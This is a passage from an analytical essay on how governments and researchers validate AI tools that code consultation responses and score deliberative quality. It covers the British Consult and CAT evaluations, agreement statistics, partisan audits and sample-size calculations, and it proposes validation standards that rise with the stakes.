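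Both tools suggest a list of themes, which officials edit. The tools then mark the themes that each answer mentions. In a consultation on the charge for cars, an answer might be marked "night buses" and "air quality". Neither tool judges whether the answer gives a good reason. By late 2025, CAT had processed about 200,000 responses in pilots. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the department has since rolled it out.

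Tools that score quality are mostly research projects:

- *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes an extension to adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform. It gives each comment an AQuA score, moves high-scoring comments to the top and marks them as top comments.
- KOSMO is a prototype from Liquid Democracy, the Berlin association behind adhocracy+, and two partners. It points out harmful and constructive contributions to human moderators, who decide how to respond. Its managing director told Democracy Technologies that "the absence of bad comments doesn't mean it's a good discussion".
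- RHETORIC, a tool for news comments, gives people feedback on the quality of a comment as they write it, and sends comments that look uncivil to a moderator. Behrendt and colleagues note in their survey that its design affected comment quality in experiments, but that participants didn't always agree with its decisions.

Their survey covers 23 tools and concludes that few such methods have been tested in practice. Some platforms manage without quality scores. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how Stanford's platform automates the speaking queue, the agenda and the nudges to speak, so that groups of ideally 8 to 15 people can run their own discussion. The software can nudge someone to speak, for example, without judging what anyone said. Ranking legislators by the quality of their speeches remains a proposal.

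### What the British evaluations measured

The evaluations of Consult and CAT are the best evidence of how governments validate such tools. They compare the themes the tool assigned to each response with those a person chose, using an F1 score averaged over responses.

| Test | Did people see the tool's themes first? | F1, tool and person | F1, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | – |
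| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, 11 test questions | No | 0.75 | – |
| CAT, 7 live questions | Yes | 0.93 | – |

The Scottish result comes from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*. The two results for CAT come from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which acknowledges that people who see a tool's answer first may anchor on it. Only the lower figure, 0.75, shows how well CAT matches people who haven't seen its answer. The gap between 0.75 and 0.93 doesn't measure anchoring, because the questions differed and the department had improved the tool in the meantime.

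For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on benefits. They left the themes that the AI tool Consult had assigned unchanged on 73% of responses. When two reviewers checked the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

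The design favours that conclusion. Suppose every reviewer starts from Consult's themes and changes 27% of responses at random, each in a different way. Consult then matches each reviewer on 73% of responses, but two reviewers match each other on $0.73^2$, or about 53%. Consult would beat the human baseline however good or bad its themes were. The real reviewers agreed more than that, so their changes weren't random. A fair baseline still needs two people who code the responses without seeing the tool's answer.

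The two percentages also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases. A separate test on responses from a campaign website shows how much the phase can matter. When two people reviewed each response, Consult's F1 with them was 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below their 0.48 with each other. When one person reviewed each response to the same three questions, Consult's F1 was 0.86. This increase is far too large to be sampling error, and the evaluation doesn't explain it.

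Both teams looked for bias against groups of respondents. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who didn't. With so many responses, the similar rates are good evidence that reviewers corrected the tool equally often for both groups, though they may also have overlooked its mistakes equally often. The Department for Transport compared CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language and found no consistent differences. The smallest groups had only a few dozen entries, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Neither team tested for differences between supporters of different parties.

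These tests also show why a tool can score well on average and still miss individual contributions. Reviewers judged that 4.5% of the responses to the benefits consultation made a substantive point that no listed theme covered. The Incubator for AI reasonably infers from this that the list missed no common theme. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and one of them may contain an objection nobody else thought of. CAT searches separately for such rare points.

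### Disclosure and appeal

British government departments publish records of the algorithms they use, following the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the record for Consult in May 2025. It names the model (GPT-4o), describes each step from prompt to output, lists the known risks and summarises an early test. In that test, a senior adviser's choice of themes counted as correct. Consult agreed with it 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two other advisers, who agreed with each other 62% of the time.

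The transparency record gives no route of appeal, on the grounds that Consult makes no decisions. People who want to challenge how a department handled their response must use that department's own procedure. This argument is reasonable as long as an official also reads the response. But DSIT announced in *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials manually reviewing every response. If the tool puts a response under the wrong theme and nobody reads it, the tool has in effect decided how the department will understand it. The record also mentions unresolved legal concerns about the need to read and consider all responses properly.

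The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. That wording doesn't mention scoring or sorting contributions to a debate, so whether it covers a particular tool would depend on the tool's intended purpose.

### The case for parity with human coders

Researchers and officials disagree about how much validation is enough. The least demanding view is that a model only has to agree with human coders as well as they agree with each other. The model would replace human coding, so it seems inconsistent to accept a trained coder's scores but reject a model's when it does equally well. The model is also cheap enough to code every speech instead of a sample.

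*GPT as a Measurement Tool* makes the most general case of this kind. It presents GABRIEL, free software that sends texts to GPT models and asks them to rate any attribute a researcher can describe in words. Two of the three authors worked on it at OpenAI, which sells access to those models, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. The code is public, however, and other researchers can repeat the tests. The main results are:

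- On more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks from over 300 hand-coded datasets, the best models had a median accuracy of 0.85.
- On 23 rated attributes, GPT-5 matched the average human rating better than a single rater did for 13, worse for three and about equally well for seven.
- Rewording the prompt in 100 ways barely changed how the models ranked excerpts from presidential speeches. For each of ten attributes, the average correlation with the standard prompt was between 0.76 and 0.98.
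- When the researchers removed all environmental content from invented speeches by Labour politicians, the average score for environmentalism fell from 94 to 2 out of 100. The model evidently wasn't inferring the score from the party.

These tests cover so many tasks that it is hard to argue models can code only a few convenient ones. But models did badly on some tasks, with accuracy of only about 0.5 at the tenth percentile, and an assembly can't tell from the median whether its own task is one of them.

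The comparison with human raters also involved little coding of text. For 21 of the 23 attributes, the model received no text and rated countries in particular years, on matters such as press freedom, from what it had learned in training. The other two attributes were the formality of sentences and the politeness of online comments. GPT-5 did slightly worse than a single rater on formality and better on politeness. Politeness is the closest of the 23 attributes to respect in the DQI, and GPT-5's politeness ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average human rating.

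The results for reworded prompts need a similar qualification, because a correlation stays the same when all the scores from one prompt shift by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't affect a researcher's ranking of speeches, but it would distort an assembly's comparison of this year's scores with last year's if someone had changed the prompt in between.

The main weakness of parity as a standard is that it depends on how good the human coders are. Liu's equivalence test showed that a program that ignores the text can match coders who barely agree with each other.

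### The case for a fixed threshold

If an assembly sets a fixed threshold, such as a kappa of at least 0.80 for every indicator, a supplier can't excuse a poor model by pointing to poor agreement among the human coders. Anyone can check whether the model meets the threshold, and if the contract names the statistic, the supplier can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

The choice of threshold is hard to defend, though. CAT had an average kappa of 0.71 in the test where people coded without seeing its answers. That is "substantial" agreement under one set of labels cited by the Department for Transport, but "moderate" under a stricter set it also cites. Kappa for individual questions ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, and ten of the 11 questions reach a threshold of 0.60, but only three reach 0.80. There is even less consensus on F1, for which the Incubator for AI found recommended minimums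 of 0.8, 0.7 and lower.

Raw agreement is no better. CAT and the human coders agreed on 93% of their decisions about whether a response mentions a theme, but the kappa of 0.71 implies that a program that never assigned a theme would agree with the human coders on about 86%.

A reliability threshold can exclude the concepts that matter most. Trained coders seldom reach 0.80 on respect for counterarguments, so an assembly that drops every indicator below that level may measure only courtesy. A threshold also doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour one side. It is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as proof that a model is good enough.

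### The case for a continuing human sample

A single test goes out of date when the model, the subject or the speakers change. The Department for Transport had to rewrite and re-test its prompts whenever it upgraded CAT's models. The Incubator for AI had generated themes for the benefits consultation before all the responses were in. After the consultation closed, a reviewer checked another 200 responses to each of the 17 questions. F1 was 0.85, so the late responses had not made the themes obsolete.

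People who want regular checks argue that model scores should count only while humans keep coding a random sample. Researchers can use the sample to detect when the model has got worse and to correct averages. Even *GPT as a Measurement Tool* accepts that model labels can bias a result unless researchers measure the errors and correct for them.

The model's own confidence cannot replace validation. The Department for Transport hoped that the probabilities behind CAT's answers would reveal doubtful cases, but they were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong. CAT now repeatedly resamples the coded responses to calculate a confidence interval for how common each theme is. This interval shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of respondents, but not whether CAT assigns the theme too often.

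Checking a model's scores against human coding is expensive, but small samples can give false reassurance. Suppose a model normally agrees with human coders on 85% of speeches and an update lowers this to 80%. A check of 200 speeches would detect the drop only about half the time. The coders also have to work without seeing the model's scores, or the check may measure how readily they accept those scores.

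### The case against scoring individuals

The strictest view is that scores may describe a debate but should never affect an individual speaker or how much a contribution counts. One reason is that random errors largely cancel out over thousands of speeches but not over the few that one person makes. Suppose two members each give ten speeches, five of them with a full justification. A model correctly codes 80% of the fully justified speeches but also codes 10% of the others as fully justified. The two members deserve the same score, but the model's counts for them will differ by two or more about a third of the time.

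People also adapt to scores. If a platform rewards comments that contain two reasons, some users will add a second reason they don't believe. If the codebook undervalues testimony, the platform will rank people who rely on testimony lower, as Young's objection would predict. *Supporting Online Discussions* illustrates the risk, because AQuA's weights could move a participant down the page for asking a genuine question.

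*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes between AI that enforces norms, which risks paternalism, and AI that helps people meet norms they already accept. Private feedback to a writer counts as help as long as the writer can ignore it, but sorting the page by score enforces a norm because the writer has no say in it.

A complete ban would also have drawbacks. Moderators already decide which comments to feature, often by instinct, and a published rule might be fairer. Behrendt and colleagues cite evidence that highlighting good comments encourages people to write better ones. The ban is right for any use of scores that automatically reduces a person's influence, but it goes too far if it also forbids private advice or a flag that prompts a moderator to read a comment.

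### A standard that rises with the stakes

Each of these views suits some uses better than others. Researchers can rely on parity and a minimum threshold to describe a large set of texts if they also correct the averages. Live use needs continuing checks. When a score affects whose contribution counts, the objections to scoring individuals apply fully. The table lists the resulting requirements, and each column adds to the one before it.

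| Evidence | Describing a body of text | Steering a live discussion | Affecting whose contribution counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human codes | Random sample of the same texts; at least two coders who can't see the model's scores | Sample from similar discussions before launch; regular samples afterwards | At least three coders, including people from the groups affected |
| Results | For each indicator and language, with full tables of codes | Share of false alerts and missed cases | Error rates for each group of speakers |
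| Prompts and models | Same conclusion with several prompts and at least two models | Similar alerts with each | A person decides every case where they differ |
| Partisan audit | If the study compares parties or camps | Before launch | Before launch and after every change, with enough cases to find a modest gap |
| Validity | If the study claims better deliberation, not just more reasons | Randomised trial of the effect on discussion | Evidence that equally good reasons score equally in different styles of speech |
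| Versions | Record of model, prompt and date | New test before any update | No changes while a process is under way |
| Disclosure | Codebook, prompt and results | Notice to participants before they join | Each person's own score and the reason for it |
| Appeal | A contact for reporting errors | The facilitator can overrule the tool and participants can object | A person who hasn't seen the score reviews the case before it takes effect |

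A study that describes a body of text, such as ten years of debates, needs accurate averages, so occasional errors on single speeches matter little. The researchers should code a random sample from the same parliament, because good results on American speeches don't show that a model can code Finnish ones. A bilingual assembly needs a sample in each language. If the model fails on one indicator, the study can leave it out and report the others. The validity evidence required depends on the study's claim. To say that members gave more reasons this year, the study needs only accurate coding of reasons. To say that they deliberated better, it also needs evidence that the score tracks something beyond the transcript, such as a rise in the Deliberative Reason Index.

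When a model helps steer a live discussion, its alerts have to be right often enough for facilitators to keep paying attention to them. Suppose 2% of messages are disrespectful, and a model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 messages, it finds 16 of the 20 disrespectful ones and raises 49 false alarms, so about three quarters of its alerts are wrong. This may be tolerable if a facilitator only has to glance at each flagged message. It isn't if the software automatically warns the speaker, because someone who already feels out of place may stop talking after a false warning.

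Accuracy also doesn't show that an alert helps. The platform should randomly withhold some alerts and compare what happens with and without them, as the Stanford researchers did with nudges to speak. The outcome measure should come from people, for example from a survey on whether participants felt heard. If the same model raises the alerts and scores the result, the trial may only show that people learned to avoid phrases the model scores poorly.

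**Some uses affect whose contribution counts**, such as ranking comments, choosing which proposals go forward and deciding which responses an official will read. The adhocracy+ extension belongs in this category even though it deletes nothing, because people read the top of a long page and skip the rest. No tool described above has the evidence listed in the last column for deliberative quality. Until one does, a platform can sort comments by time, by topic or at random, and use quality scores only to suggest comments that a moderator might feature.

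An appeal at this level has to reach someone who can change the result before the assembly votes. If the review arrives later, the speaker has lost that chance to influence the decision. The reviewer should also judge the contribution before seeing the model's score and rationale.

### How many speeches a partisan audit needs

An audit that finds no significant difference between parties may simply be too small. Suppose a model misses 10% of full justifications in party A's speeches and 20% in party B's. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of speeches with a full justification that each party needs is

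$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the result is about 199.

Only speeches that contain a justification count toward this number, because those are the only ones where the model can miss one. If one speech in ten has a full justification, people must code about 2,000 speeches from each party to find 199. At Bosley's estimate of $10 a speech, having one person code the speeches from two parties would cost about $40,000. With four parties there are six pairs to compare, and a simple adjustment for the extra tests raises the requirement to about 307 justifications, or 3,070 speeches, per party.

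The calculation assumes that the human codes are correct. Suppose instead that a single coder finds 90% of the justifications and wrongly marks one in 5% of the other speeches. In 2,000 speeches, the coder marks 180 real justifications and 90 that aren't there. If the model also wrongly marks a justification in 5% of the other speeches, independently of the coder, it appears to miss nearly all of those 90. Its apparent miss rates are then 38% for party A and 45% for party B. The gap shrinks from ten points to less than seven, and detecting it takes about 6,350 speeches per party. With the majority vote of three such coders, if they err independently, the apparent rates are 15% and 25%, and about 2,750 speeches per party are enough. The total work is greater because three people code each speech, but the audit measures the model's errors much more accurately.

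To save money, auditors can have people code more of the speeches that other models flag as likely to contain a justification, using the same weighting as for other rare codes. Checking only the speeches in which the audited model found a justification would leave out all the speeches where it missed one.

Many assemblies will never produce enough speeches for their own audit, since reaching 4,000 would take about 70 debates like the one on women's issues in the Commons. Small assemblies could pool their transcripts and share one audit if they use the same codebook, language and model. Each would still need a local sample to check that the results apply to its own debates. An assembly that can't do either can still use a model to describe its debates as a whole, but has no basis for using the scores to decide whose speech matters.
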